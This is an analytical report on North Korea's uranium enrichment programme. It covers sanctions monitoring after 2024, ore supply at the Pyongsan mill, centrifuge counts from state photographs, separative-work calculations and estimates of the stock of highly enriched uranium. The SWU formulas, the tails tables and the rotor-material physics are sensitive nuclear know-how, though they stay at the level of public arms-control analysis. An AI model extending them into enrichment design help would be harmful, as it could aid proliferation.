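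None of this proves the lathes made centrifuge rotors. A finished cylinder is visible beside one of them, but Pollack said it could be part of another weapon. He and Kemp relied on a wider pattern of evidence, which Kemp described to MIT News. They searched North Korean journals, research reports and patents for work that a centrifuge programme would need, such as a steelworks adapting its process to make unusually strong steel, or electronics for controlling a fast rotor. There was too much material to read, so they used propaganda, leaders' travel and official awards to workers to pick out a handful of factories from thousands. No single finding meant much, but many related activities in the same period suggested that North Korea was learning to supply its own centrifuge programme.

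Kemp said he and Pollack had established that North Korea could carry out a few critical processes on an industrial scale, but had evidence only of research on others. A year earlier, Albright and Walrond reported that European intelligence officials had told them North Korea was buying raw materials in China. These purchases suggested that it was making its own ring magnets, which centrifuge bearings need, and perhaps its own maraging steel.

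Home production makes trade records much less useful for counting centrifuges. An order for 8,000 casings points to roughly 8,000 machines, but a lathe can keep making rotors for years, and raw metal can go into many products. Kemp told MIT News that US intelligence had largely depended on counting imports, and that fewer imports would make the programme's growth harder to judge. Pollack went further, saying in a Seoul speech reported by Quartz that outsiders could not reliably detect an expansion. His view was too pessimistic about extensions to known buildings, which satellites have since detected within weeks, but it fits the record on new sites better. A purchase can still point to an expansion, but a lack of purchases no longer suggests that there isn't one.

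Home production might also explain a gap in the records. Heinonen noted in 2020 that there was no evidence of the country buying maraging steel, although it had sought casings for thousands of P-2 machines. North Korea may have made the steel, bought it unnoticed, or built the rotors from something weaker. Heinonen thought that home-made parts might be weaker and of lower quality, which would reduce output. Because the purchase records do not show what the rotors were made of, they do not resolve Carlin and Hecker's doubts about the figure of 4 SWU per machine.

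However, North Korea still buys abroad. Daniel Salisbury of King's College London said in RUSI's *North Korea 'Shopping for Mass Destruction', Expert Warns* (2024) that its weapons programmes had still relied on imports in recent years. He meant weapons of mass destruction in general, including missiles, so this does not show that the centrifuge plants still need foreign parts.

### Sanctions monitoring since 2024

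For more than a decade, a UN panel of experts published reports on how North Korea evaded sanctions. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and its mandate expired on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In October 2024, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. They include the United States, South Korea and Japan, but not China, where Albright and Walrond located North Korea's main purchasing network.

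The new Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published reports on military cooperation with Russia in May 2025 and on cyber activities that October. Its third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that workers abroad earned the government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The team says this money helps pay for the weapons programmes, but none of the three reports focuses mainly on purchases of nuclear equipment.

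The team also has less authority. According to Security Council Report, some Council members appear to feel that it does not carry the same weight as a body the Council created. Its information comes from the participating governments and from open sources. The team gave 35 countries advance notice of its findings on workers so that they could respond. Giving notice in the same way could help to trace a suspicious sale of machine tools, if the seller's government cooperated.

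The end of the UN panel probably reduced outside knowledge of North Korea's centrifuges less than it might seem. Heinonen found that the panel reviewed the enrichment programme in 2012 and 2013, but that its later reports relied mainly on satellite imagery of Yongbyon and contained no tangible information on nuclear purchases. The larger loss may be the panel's assessments of whether the plants were running, which drew on more than commercial images.

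Russia may now also be helping the programme. *Evaluating Russian support for North Korea's nuclear weapons* (Crawford, Saiz Erausquin and Pawlus, 2026) examines how Russian technical and financial support might be advancing it. A state that supplies goods deliberately does not need false customs papers, so the methods that exposed Optronic would be of little use in detecting such supplies.

### How much uranium the ore could supply

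North Korea's centrifuges need uranium, wherever their parts came from. There are no official figures for the country's uranium production (Kurbanbekov, 2019), so outsiders have to estimate it. The only confirmed working uranium mill is at Pyongsan, where a pipeline carries crushed ore from the mine next door. Other plants convert the mill's concentrate, known as yellowcake, to UF6 for the centrifuges or to metal for the older reactor.

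*Assessing Uranium Ore Processing Activities Using Satellite Imagery at Pyongsan* (Park, McNulty and colleagues, 2021) estimates the Pyongsan mill's capacity from the size of its equipment. One circular tank, where crushed ore settles out of water, is 17 metres across and could handle 370 to 1,500 tonnes of ore a day, depending on the ore. After comparing this with other tanks and the scale of the whole mill, Park and colleagues estimated 750 to 1,200 tonnes a day.

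Over 300 working days, that comes to between 225,000 and 360,000 tonnes of ore a year. Park and colleagues assumed that the ore was 0.03 percent uranium and that the mill recovered 80 percent of it:

360,000 tonnes × 0.0003 × 0.8 = about 86 tonnes of uranium

The lower figure for ore gives 54 tonnes. If all of it went into weapons material and North Korea had enough centrifuges, it could make 200 to 350 kilograms of HEU a year.

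Park and colleagues used an earlier estimate of North Korea's total enrichment capacity, 35,000 SWU a year, to calculate that its plants could make about 160 kilograms of HEU from 165,000 tonnes of ore. That was less than half the ore the mill could process, so they concluded that centrifuge capacity rather than ore limited production at the time, and that North Korea did not need a second mill of similar size.

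Since then, the enrichment plants have grown. Lair's estimate of 354 kilograms of HEU a year is slightly more than the mill could support even at full capacity, and the reactors need uranium too. Park and colleagues estimate that the older reactor needs about 250,000 tonnes of ore every two to three years, and the light-water reactor 150,000 tonnes every eighteen months. Together they would need roughly 180,000 to 225,000 tonnes a year. With the mill at full capacity, the remaining ore would be enough for only about 130 to 170 kilograms of HEU a year, less than half of Lair's total.

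The grade of the ore is too uncertain to conclude from this that the centrifuges are short of uranium. Geological studies suggest an average of 0.01 to 0.03 percent, and Park and colleagues used the top of that range. At 0.01 percent, the mill's maximum would fall to about 115 kilograms of HEU a year, even if none of the uranium went to the reactors. A Hungarian embassy telegram from 1979 gave grades of 0.26 percent for one North Korean mine and 0.086 percent for another. At the lower of those two grades, the maximum would be about 1,000 kilograms a year. The richest ore has probably been mined by now, but North Korea may still have yellowcake from earlier years.

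An estimate based on the mill's waste is much lower. Nearly all the rock that enters a uranium mill comes out as wet, sandy tailings, which Pyongsan pumps across a river into a pond. Park and colleagues estimated that the pond held less than 300,000 tonnes of solids. That averages about 16,500 tonnes of ore a year since the first satellite image in 2003, one-twentieth of what the mill could process. If the ore is 0.03 percent uranium, that would be enough for only about 16 kilograms of HEU a year.

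That is hard to believe, because Lewis and Lair estimated the capacity of Kangson's main hall alone at about 70 kilograms a year. One load of fuel for the older reactor would also have needed most of the ore processed in those 18 years. Park and colleagues called the result "highly suspicious" and warned that they knew the pond's depth only roughly. The pond may be deeper than they thought, the ore may be richer, or some of the waste may be elsewhere. North Korea may also have drawn on old stocks or run another mill.

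Yellowcake shipments could also be used to measure output, but they are almost as hard to detect as UF6 cylinders. Park and colleagues calculated that the mill would produce about seven tonnes a month at full capacity, and a single railway wagon could carry one or two months' output. Better measurements of the tailings pond are more promising. Park and colleagues suggest combining sharper images with elevation models and estimates of the water's depth to work out how much ore the mill has processed. Analysts would still need the ore's grade to convert that figure into kilograms of uranium, and they cannot measure the grade from orbit.

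## Counting centrifuges and calculating yearly output

Ore supply and centrifuge capacity both limit how much HEU North Korea can make. No outsider has measured the centrifuge capacity, so analysts calculate it in steps, from the size of a hall to the number of centrifuges and then to kilograms a year. Until 2024 they had to guess the number of centrifuges, mostly from floor space. State media then published photographs of the halls in September 2024, January 2025 and June 2026, which let analysts start counting. They now agree closely about the older halls. For the second Yongbyon plant, two groups both report 28 cascades, but one group's estimate of the number of centrifuges is twice the other's.

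### From a hall to kilograms a year

Kangson's main hall makes a convenient example. Lair measures it at 93 by 24 metres and counts 24 cascades of 164 centrifuges. He uses the North Korean engineer's figure of 4 SWU a year for each machine, and his totals imply that a kilogram of HEU takes about 215 SWU:

24 cascades × 164 centrifuges × 4 SWU ÷ 215 SWU per kilogram = about 73 kilograms a year

An error in any step changes the result in proportion, so if the centrifuges managed only 2 SWU each instead of 4, the hall would make half as much. Analysts can measure a hall from orbit to within about ten percent and count centrifuges where a photograph shows them, but the 4 SWU figure is much less certain because it comes from one conversation in 2010. The result is also a capacity rather than a record of production, because the calculation assumes that every centrifuge runs all year for the weapons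 programme.

### How much work a kilogram takes

The last step, from SWU to kilograms, is a matter of physics plus an assumption about how the operators run the plant. The work depends on the share of uranium-235 in three streams: the feed that enters, the product, and the waste, which engineers call tails. Physicists give each stream a value that depends on its share of uranium-235, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

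They chose this function because it makes a centrifuge's yearly contribution roughly the same whatever the concentration of the gas inside it. One number can then describe a machine whether it makes LEU or HEU. The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. The separative work is the value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the one that enters:

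SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed. All the uranium fed in comes out as product or tails, so F = P + W. The same is true of the uranium-235 alone, so F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 percent HEU from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The two balances give the amount of feed:

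F = (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kilograms

That leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work is:

1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 = about 193 SWU

The separative work needed to produce a given amount of enriched uranium is a small difference between two large terms, so it is sensitive to how much uranium-235 remains in the tails (the depleted uranium). Operators who leave less uranium-235 behind need less uranium feed but more separative work.

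| Tails | Natural uranium per kilogram of HEU | SWU per kilogram of HEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 218 kg | 193 |
| 0.27% | 203 kg | 202 |
| 0.23% | 187 kg | 215 |
| 0.17% | 166 kg | 242 |

The engineer who briefed Hecker in 2010 gave average tails of 0.27 percent, in a passage that Lewis and colleagues quote. At 202 SWU per kilogram, his plant of 8,000 SWU a year could make 40 kilograms of HEU annually, matching Hecker's estimate. More recent estimates use more separative work per kilogram. Lair's totals work out to 215 SWU per kilogram, and VERTIC's national figures, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports as 90,900 SWU and 375 kilograms a year, work out to 242.

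Tails of 0.23 and 0.17 percent would produce those two ratios. A country short of ore might well choose low tails, since lowering them from 0.3 to 0.17 percent cuts the uranium needed by nearly a quarter. But the higher ratios may instead allow for losses. The formula gives the minimum work, assuming an ideal cascade in which gas streams of different concentrations never mix. The Pakistani method that Albright describes reaches weapons grade in four steps. A real plant wastes some work between steps, and more when machines fail or operators restart a cascade.

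Most of the work of making HEU goes into producing LEU first. One kilogram of HEU needs about 28 kilograms of LEU at 3.5 percent, and making that LEU takes 122 of the 193 SWU. A weapons programme therefore needs most of its centrifuges for LEU, and a hall laid out to make LEU may still serve the programme. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* found that the cascades in the photographs resemble known designs for LEU. It suggested that North Korea might have HEU cascades it has not shown, or might feed enriched uranium through the LEU cascades again. Lair's figure of 73 kilograms of HEU for Kangson's main hall is best understood as the hall's share of the national total, since the final steps could take place in another building.

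### What the photographs added

Before the photographs were available, analysts estimated the number of centrifuges in a hall by multiplying its area by roughly one centrifuge per square metre, the density of the hall that Hecker saw. Later halls could have been much more densely packed, but analysts cannot tell from a roof how close together the machines are.

38 North tried to count the centrifuges directly in its first study of the pictures, within days of their release in September 2024. Its analysts could see about 70 centrifuges in each row of the large hall. Each section had four rows, two on each side of a central run of piping, which made about 280 centrifuges. The analysts counted six sections, three on each side of the hall, for a total of about 1,680. With several hundred more in the second room, they arrived at over 2,000.

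Lewis and Lair later put 3,936 centrifuges in the same large hall. They count cascades of 164 machines, so a section of two cascades would hold 328, in four rows of 82. Six sections would hold 1,968, half their total for the hall. 38 North's lower count seems to cover the full width of the hall but only one of the two sets of sections standing end to end, and to miss about a dozen machines in each row.

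Analysts need to match a photograph to a building because a picture taken from a platform doesn't show how far the rows of centrifuges continue beyond the frame or how large the room is. Once they know the photograph shows Kangson, they can measure the hall's length and width in the 2002 satellite image and work out how many more machines would fit. If they choose the wrong building, the rest of the count will be wrong too.

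The January 2025 photographs showed a second hall that Lewis and Lair could measure. South Korean officials judged it to be at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea’s newly unveiled HEU facility*. Its layout closely resembled that of the hall in the September pictures, but the officials noticed signs of ageing and concluded that it was an older plant and not an unknown third site. Lewis and Lair also placed the hall at Yongbyon, and found that North Korea had fitted eight cascades side by side there in less than 15 metres.

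VERTIC approached the same problem by comparing state photographs with satellite images of the halls and mapping the rows with 3D modelling, according to Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea’s largest nuclear expansion yet*. To help count the machines in each row, its analysts used the repeating reflections of light on the casings. Distant casings overlap in a picture taken along a row, so the regular bright spots can be easier to count than the machines themselves.

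These methods count casings, which may be empty or idle. 38 North noted that some centrifuges in the second room were not yet connected and that the pictures did not show whether the others worked. North Korea also chose what to photograph. Some published counts apply the layout seen in one hall to another that no outsider has seen.

### The halls one by one

In November 2026 Lair, working with Ford and Lewis, updated the table that he and Lewis had published in June 2025. The figures for the five older halls did not change. The floor space per centrifuge comes from Lair's measurements, except at the second plant, where it comes from measurements by Lewis and Lair.

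| Hall | Cascades | Centrifuges | SWU a year | HEU, kg a year | Floor per centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 24 | 3,936 | 15,744 | 73 | 0.57 m² |
| Kangson, annex | 12 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 | 0.43 m² |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 12 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 | 0.76 m² |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 16 | 2,624 | 10,496 | 49 | 0.50 m² |
| Yongbyon, extension of 2021–22 | 12 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 | 0.56 m² |
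| *Five older halls* | *76* | *12,464* | *49,856* | *232* | |
| Second Yongbyon plant | 28 | 4,592 | 18,368 | 85 | 0.50 m² |
| L-shaped addition, if it holds centrifuges | 12 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 37 | |
| *Total* | *116* | *19,024* | *76,096* | *354* | |

The predictions for Kangson were too high. In 2018 Albright expected 5,500 to 6,300 centrifuges on a single floor, and the highest intelligence estimate was 12,000 on two floors. Albright had multiplied the building's whole footprint, 5,500 square metres, by slightly more than one machine per square metre, the highest density he knew of in a Pakistani-style plant. The centrifuge hall turned out to fill less than half the footprint but to hold nearly 1.8 machines per square metre, so the two errors partly cancelled out. At Yongbyon, where analysts had a better idea of the size of the halls, the same assumed density gave results that were too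 low. Lewis and colleagues expected 2,000 centrifuges in the second hall, a quarter fewer than the later count.

An American official's claim in The Diplomat that Kangson produced twice as much as Yongbyon does not fit the later count of both Yongbyon halls. It would be exactly right for the first hall alone, since Kangson's 3,936 centrifuges are twice that hall's 1,968. The official may have been repeating an assessment from before the second hall opened in 2013, or one that greatly overestimated the number of centrifuges at Kangson.

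Guesses about the total outside Yongbyon were more accurate, and they didn't depend on knowing that Kangson was the site. In 2023 Sulgiye Park, who had led the study of the Pyongsan mill, assumed about 4,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon and perhaps another 4,000 at a hidden site. Carlin and Hecker also assumed as much capacity outside Yongbyon as inside. Lewis and Lair count 3,936 centrifuges in Kangson's main hall.

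### Twenty-eight cascades, but how many centrifuges?

VERTIC's study of the second Yongbyon plant, as Open Nuclear Network summarises it, estimates that the plant has about 9,184 centrifuges and can produce around 160 kilograms of HEU a year, compared with Lair's estimates of 4,592 centrifuges and 85 kilograms. These totals work out to 328 centrifuges in each of VERTIC's 28 cascades and 164 in each of Lair's.

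The groups agree about the older halls. According to Straight Arrow News, VERTIC counts about 10,500 working centrifuges in Kangson's main hall and the three Yongbyon halls, and Lewis and Lair's figures for those four halls add up to 10,496. The Kangson annex brings their total to 12,464, which is also consistent with VERTIC's national capacity of 90,900 SWU. With 9,184 more at the second plant, the country would have 21,648 centrifuges. That works out to 4.2 SWU per machine, the middle of the range of 3.7 to 4.7 that VERTIC adopted in 2025.

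Analysts use the word "cascade" in two different ways when describing the first Yongbyon hall. The six cascades that the engineer described to Hecker held about 333 centrifuges each, or 344 by Albright's count. Lewis and Lair divide the same hall into twelve cascades of 164, so one of the engineer's cascades corresponds to two of theirs. VERTIC's figure of 328 centrifuges per cascade matches the engineer's usage. In the layout 38 North describes, an analyst could count the rows on both sides of the central piping as one cascade or as two.

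The groups also arrive at different numbers of centrifuges, apparently because VERTIC counts a second floor. Lewis and Lair considered three scenarios for a single floor, with 24, 28 and 32 cascades producing 73, 85 and 98 kilograms a year. Their figure of 28 comes from the middle scenario. VERTIC has 28 of the larger cascades on two floors, with 14 on each. That makes 4,592 centrifuges per floor, the same number that Lewis and Lair fitted into the whole building.

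Lair's 2026 table keeps the middle scenario unchanged, although the IAEA had by then reported cascades on both floors. The gap most likely exists because his figure covers one floor and VERTIC's covers two. Both counts are 28 because VERTIC's units are also twice as large.

The numbers also fit another explanation. 38 North's briefing on the June 2026 photographs cites an expert's estimate of about 4,600 centrifuges in 28 cascades in a two-storey building. The smaller cascades would then be spread over both floors, with about 2,300 centrifuges on each. Each machine would have about one square metre of floor, more than in any other hall in Lair's table and twice as much as in the second Yongbyon hall. Engineers might leave that much space if the new machines were larger or if part of a floor had another use. But the Kangson annex, the most recent hall before this one, is the most crowded of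 all, so VERTIC's count seems more plausible.

Reuters reported the IAEA's figure of up to 28 cascades at the new plant, but the agency could not confirm how many centrifuges each one contains, so the total remains uncertain. News reports have added to the confusion by comparing numbers of cascades across plants. For example, Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) compares these 28 cascades with about 24 at Kangson. The new plant would have about a sixth more centrifuges than Kangson's main hall if both numbers refer to the smaller cascades, but more than twice as many if the 28 are the larger kind.

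Kim Jong Un said during the June visit that the country's capacity to produce weapons-grade nuclear material had "more than doubled" in five years, according to Davenport, which allows a rough check on the centrifuge count. On Lewis and Lair's count, North Korea had 8,528 centrifuges at the start of 2021. The Yongbyon extension and the Kangson annex raised that by less than half, so if Kim meant uranium alone and there are no other plants, his claim holds only if the new plant is counted too. Adding 4,592 centrifuges for the new plant gives 17,056, exactly double the 2021 number, while adding 9,184 gives two and a half times that number. "More than doubled" fits the larger count slightly better, but Kim was making a political boast and may have included plutonium.

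The choice makes a large difference to the national total, even though Lair's 354 kilograms a year is close to VERTIC's 375. Lair's figure includes 37 kilograms from the L-shaped addition at Yongbyon, which VERTIC's figure excludes and which may not hold centrifuges at all. Without the addition, Lair's total is 317 kilograms, which would rise to about 403 if he counted 9,184 centrifuges at the second plant and changed nothing else.

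### What the rotors are made of

Photographs cannot improve the figure of 4 SWU per centrifuge, because the casing hides the rotor. Lewis and Lair consider the figure consistent with the P-2, with customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s, and with how the machines look today. The customs data and the machines' appearance support a P-2 design, but neither shows that North Korea made or bought the maraging steel that a P-2 rotor needs. The trade records contain no known purchase of it.

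Carlin and Hecker base their warning that the estimates could be four times too high on a comparison with Iran. They note in 38 North that Iran's first centrifuges, which had rotors of high-strength aluminium, typically produced 1 SWU a year or less each. If North Korea's machines performed as badly, the 12,464 centrifuges in the older halls could make only 58 kilograms of HEU a year instead of 232.

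Using aluminium would probably not by itself reduce capacity fourfold. A spinning rotor must withstand a stress equal to its density multiplied by the square of its wall speed, so its highest speed is the square root of strength divided by density. That speed is roughly 425 metres a second for high-strength aluminium alloys and roughly 525 for maraging steel. Since capacity rises with about the square of the speed, an aluminium rotor would have about a third less capacity than a steel one of the same size. The rest of the fourfold gap reflects how poorly Iran's early machines worked. With well-made aluminium centrifuges, the older halls could have a capacity of about 150 kilograms a year, so the factor of four is better treated as a worst case than as the expected result of using aluminium.

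The light-water reactor needs LEU, but its fuel requirement doesn't show which kind of centrifuge North Korea used. By Carlin and Hecker's figures, a full load of fuel is about four tonnes, which would take roughly 17,000 SWU. The first hall could produce that in a little over two years at 4 SWU per machine, or in about nine years at 1 SWU. The reactor did not start until 13 years after Hecker's visit, which would have been long enough in either case.

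The centrifuges may also be better than the estimates assume. 38 North's first study of the 2024 photographs described them as a more advanced design than the P-2, citing cooling coils, heavy footings, and fast-acting valves and vibration sensors that isolate a failing machine before it damages others nearby. Most of these features protect the centrifuges but do not necessarily make them enrich uranium faster. Carlin and Hecker agreed about the coils and thought they might mean that the rotors spin faster, perhaps because North Korea had switched to composite materials such as carbon fibre. They expected only a modest gain, because the new machines looked about as long as the old ones and Iran had reportedly struggled to get more output from composite rotors.

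VERTIC gave the differences less weight. It found the photographed machines consistent in size with the G-2, the European original of the P-2, and kept its estimate close to 4 SWU, though it acknowledged that the internal parts might have improved. During the September 2024 visit, state media reported that North Korea was ready to move to a new type of centrifuge, according to Arms Control Today's *North Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Facility*. In June 2026, state media said the new Yongbyon plant had "more sophisticated technologies" but did not specify them. Lewis and colleagues had already found a 2016 North Korean paper on improving centrifuge efficiency. For comparison, they noted that Iran claimed about 16 SWU a year for an advanced machine it was developing.

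### How the yearly estimates compare

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2025 that the main plants could make about 180 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, and 215 to 230 once the Kangson annex was fully working. NK News reported that the upper figure was more than 50% higher than an earlier estimate. The Korea Daily reported that South Korean intelligence put the capacity at 200 to 240 kilograms a year.

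| Estimate | Plants included | Centrifuges | HEU, kg a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, 2021 | Yongbyon, with the extension then under construction | 5,000 | 100 |
| Carlin and Hecker, 2024 | Yongbyon, first two halls | about 4,000 | 80 |
| South Korean intelligence, 2025 | Yongbyon and Kangson | 10,000–12,000 | 200–240 |
| Institute for Science and International Security, 2025 | Yongbyon and Kangson, with the annex | not given | 215–230 |
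| Lewis and Lair, 2025 | Five older halls | 12,464 | 232 |
| VERTIC, before the second plant | Five older halls | about 12,460, from its totals | 215 |
| Lair, 2026 | Older halls, second plant, L-shaped addition | 19,024 | 354 |
| VERTIC, 2026 | Older halls and second plant | about 21,650, from its totals | 375 |

For the older halls, every estimate since the photographs falls between 200 and 240 kilograms of HEU a year. The estimates agree partly because the photographs narrowed the number of centrifuges, and partly because they share assumptions. The South Korean figures work out at 20 grams per centrifuge, which is what 4 SWU per centrifuge and 200 SWU per kilogram would give. If the engineer misled Hecker about the centrifuges' output in 2010, most of these estimates would be wrong by the same factor.

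VERTIC's result for the older halls is only 7 percent lower than Lewis and Lair's, but their intermediate steps also differ by more than this gap suggests. VERTIC assumes that each centrifuge does 5 percent more work and that each kilogram of HEU requires 13 percent more, and these differences partly offset each other.

Another expert cited by 38 North gave a range of 100 to 200 kilograms a year for the second plant alone. That range includes VERTIC's estimate of 160 kilograms but is higher than Lair's estimate of 85. A range this wide is reasonable while the number of centrifuges in a cascade remains uncertain.

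The totals in the table don't subtract the LEU that North Korea uses as reactor fuel. If the light-water reactor took a full load of four tonnes every eighteen months, the interval that the Pyongsan study assumed, making its fuel would take about 11,600 SWU a year. At Lair's rate, that is enough for 54 kilograms of HEU, nearly a quarter of the older halls' capacity. The reactor may run much less than this assumes, and Carlin and Hecker wrote that they did not know how North Korea divides its enrichment between fuel and bombs.

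## How much enriched uranium has accumulated, and how unconfirmed plants widen the range

A plant's capacity is what its centrifuges could make in a year, while the stock of HEU is everything North Korea's centrifuges have made, minus whatever the country has used up. To estimate the stock, analysts need to know when each hall began enriching, how much of the time it ran, how many machines broke, and how much of its output became reactor fuel. They also have to decide whether North Korea has halls they don't know about. Satellite images help least with these questions. Estimates of yearly capacity at the older halls now agree to within about 20 percent, but estimates of the stock still differ severalfold.

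### How the uncertainty adds up

Four halls were probably enriching before 2026, and Lair's capacities for them make a convenient example. Suppose that Kangson's main hall started at the beginning of 2004, the first Yongbyon hall in 2011, the second in 2014 and the Yongbyon extension in the middle of 2022, and that none of them ever stopped. By the end of 2025 they would have made:

(73 × 22) + (37 × 15) + (49 × 12) + (37 × 3.5) = about 2,880 kilograms

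The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the earlier changes in place.

| Assumption | HEU by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kangson from 2004, no stoppages, no reactor fuel | 2,880 kg |
| Kangson from 2011 instead | 2,370 kg |
| All halls productive 70 percent of the time | 1,660 kg |
| Three loads of fuel for the light-water reactor | 1,420 kg |

Three ordinary changes to the assumptions halve the estimated stock. The later date for Kangson comes from Albright, who assumed in *North Korean Nuclear Weapons Arsenal* (2023) that a second plant started between 2006 and 2010. The 70 percent running time is only an illustration. Hecker said in 38 North's *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Stockpiles* (2021) that centrifuges "pretty much operate 24/7", while Albright believed that the plants had run into significant inefficiencies when making weapons-grade uranium. Yongbyon also seems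 to have stopped for part of 2021, and a full year's stop in its first two halls would have reduced output by 86 kilograms. An error in the assumed running time adds to the error in the estimate every year, unlike an error in a starting date, which has a fixed effect.

The reactor takes fuel enriched to between 2.2 and 4.0 percent, with an average of 3.5 percent, according to *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024). A four-tonne load needs about as much separative work as 79 kilograms of HEU. The example allows for three loads, including the one used to start the reactor in October 2023, a replacement eighteen months later, and a third in preparation. North Korea may have made much more fuel than that. Hecker pointed out that the enlarged Yongbyon plant could produce a load in a year, and that the reactor's long delays had given the operators plenty of time to stockpile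 fuel.

LEU in storage is awkward to count because most of the enrichment work needed to make HEU has already gone into it. A hall the size of Kangson's could turn four tonnes of it into about 140 kilograms of HEU in roughly eight months.

Two larger uncertainties widen the range much further. If the rotors were as poor as in Carlin and Hecker's worst case, the estimate in the last line of the table would fall from 1,420 kilograms to about 180. If North Korea had run a hidden plant as large as Kangson's main hall continuously since 2011, the estimate in the first line would rise to almost 4,000 kilograms.

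Neither extreme is likely, because several assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction. Albright accounts for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which software picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the stock, and repeats this thousands of times. High values for one quantity are often combined with low values for another, so most results fall in a fairly narrow band. But a mistake common to every run, such as the wrong output per centrifuge or a missing plant, shifts the band away from the true figure without making it wider.

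### Hecker's estimate and the model behind it

In *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment*, Bistline, Blum and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate total capacity from how many centrifuges North Korea could build with the parts it could get, rather than by counting plants. Experts reviewed 30 components, materials and tools and chose seven that might run short, including maraging steel, high-strength aluminium and pivot bearings. Hecker, who was on the team, and his colleague Chaim Braun then gave low and high guesses for how much of each had come from Europe, Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan.

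The team linked these guesses in a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected probabilities in which evidence about one item changes the odds for others. From it they drew 10,000 random sets of supplies and worked out the mix of P-1 and P-2 centrifuges that would give the highest capacity from each set. They calculated a machine's yearly output from the wall speed V in metres a second, the rotor length Z in metres and an efficiency e:

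SWU = V² × Z × e ÷ 33,000

At the central values for the strongest maraging steel, a rotor speed of 480 metres a second and 60 percent efficiency, a P-2 centrifuge produces 4.2 SWU a year per metre of rotor. With a weaker grade, at 390 metres a second and 40 percent, the figure is 1.8. Even a centrifuge with a steel rotor could therefore produce much less than the engineer told Hecker.

The median result was 35,400 separative work units (SWU) a year, with an 81 percent chance that North Korea had more than the 8,000 it had claimed in 2010. In 14 percent of the runs, it had almost no enrichment capacity because it could not get ring magnets or special oils. Hecker thought there was less than a 5 percent chance that he had seen a mock-up. When the team assumed that countries would be more willing to sell if others were also selling, the median rose to 52,200 SWU a year. The team called all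 these figures illustrative.

The original median has turned out to be close to later counts. Lewis and Lair's figures for the three halls that existed in 2014 add up to 34,112 SWU a year, so the known halls can account for all the capacity that Bistline and colleagues expected. The match must have been partly luck, because changing one assumption moves their result by nearly half.

In 2021 Hecker told 38 North that his Stanford team put HEU capacity at about 175 kilograms a year. With the tails the engineer described, 35,400 SWU would produce that amount, so the figure probably came from this model. He estimated a stock of 600 to 950 kilograms at the end of 2020. At 175 kilograms a year, even 950 kilograms would take less than five and a half years to make, so he must have assumed that much of the capacity was recent or that a good deal of it had gone into LEU.

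By September 2024, Carlin and Hecker wrote in 38 North, they believed that North Korea had enough HEU for "50 or so tactical nuclear weapons", though it could have considerably more, or a lot less. At the 25 kilograms per weapon that Hecker had used in 2021, 50 weapons would require 1,250 kilograms.

### How a new plant changes the past

Albright's estimates of North Korea's enriched uranium stock have risen much faster than its centrifuges could have produced the material. Kurbanbekov, Woo and Chirayath (2019), in *Analysis of the DPRK’s Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, report two scenarios that he published in 2015. The median stock was 100 kilograms if Yongbyon was the only plant, and 240 kilograms if an unconfirmed second plant with 2,000 to 3,000 centrifuges had made highly enriched uranium between 2005 and 2010.

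Albright's median estimate for the end of 2022 was 1,770 kilograms, with 90 percent of his results between 1,425 and 2,185. By then he assumed at least one secret plant, and possibly two, with 4,000 to 6,000 centrifuges between them. These assumptions also raised his estimate for the start of 2015 to at least 500 kilograms, more than twice the higher of the two estimates he had made that year. When analysts assume an additional plant, or a larger one, they also add the uranium it would have produced since it opened.

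His estimate of 7,000 to 10,000 centrifuges in total from 2015 onwards has held up well. Lewis and Lair later counted 8,528 in the halls that existed before 2021. But every case in his range assumes a secret plant, so the range reflects his uncertainty about that plant's size and how well it worked, but not about whether it existed. That was a large assumption in 2023, when specialists were still arguing about Kangson, although it now looks right.

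### Why VERTIC's range narrowed

In the same year, VERTIC gave a much wider range for possible HEU production up to the end of 2023, from 280 kilograms to 2.1 tonnes. *North Korean Fissile Material* (Christopher, Gregg and Grove, 2023) describes its model, which simulates the whole fuel cycle using probability distributions for "known and inferred facilities". In 2025 VERTIC issued a new range of 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of that year. This reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest figures from more than seven to less than one and a half.

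VERTIC says it changed its estimate because the state photographs showed more centrifuges in the newer halls than it had assumed, and because it had settled on one set of the scenarios it considered viable in 2023. The second reason seems to account for most of the change. At VERTIC's rates, the four halls then running could have added about 360 kilograms in two years, which covers most of the rise at the top of the range but far less of the rise at the bottom. Doubling the number of centrifuges throughout the programme's history would have raised the low estimate from 280 kilograms to 560, and two more years at the full rate would bring it to about 920. Roughly 900 kilograms of the increase must therefore come from dropping the low scenarios.

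Before September 2024, an analyst could reasonably suppose that Kangson made centrifuge parts and that all enrichment happened at Yongbyon. The photographs made that view very hard to defend, so there was good reason to drop scenarios without a large plant outside Yongbyon.

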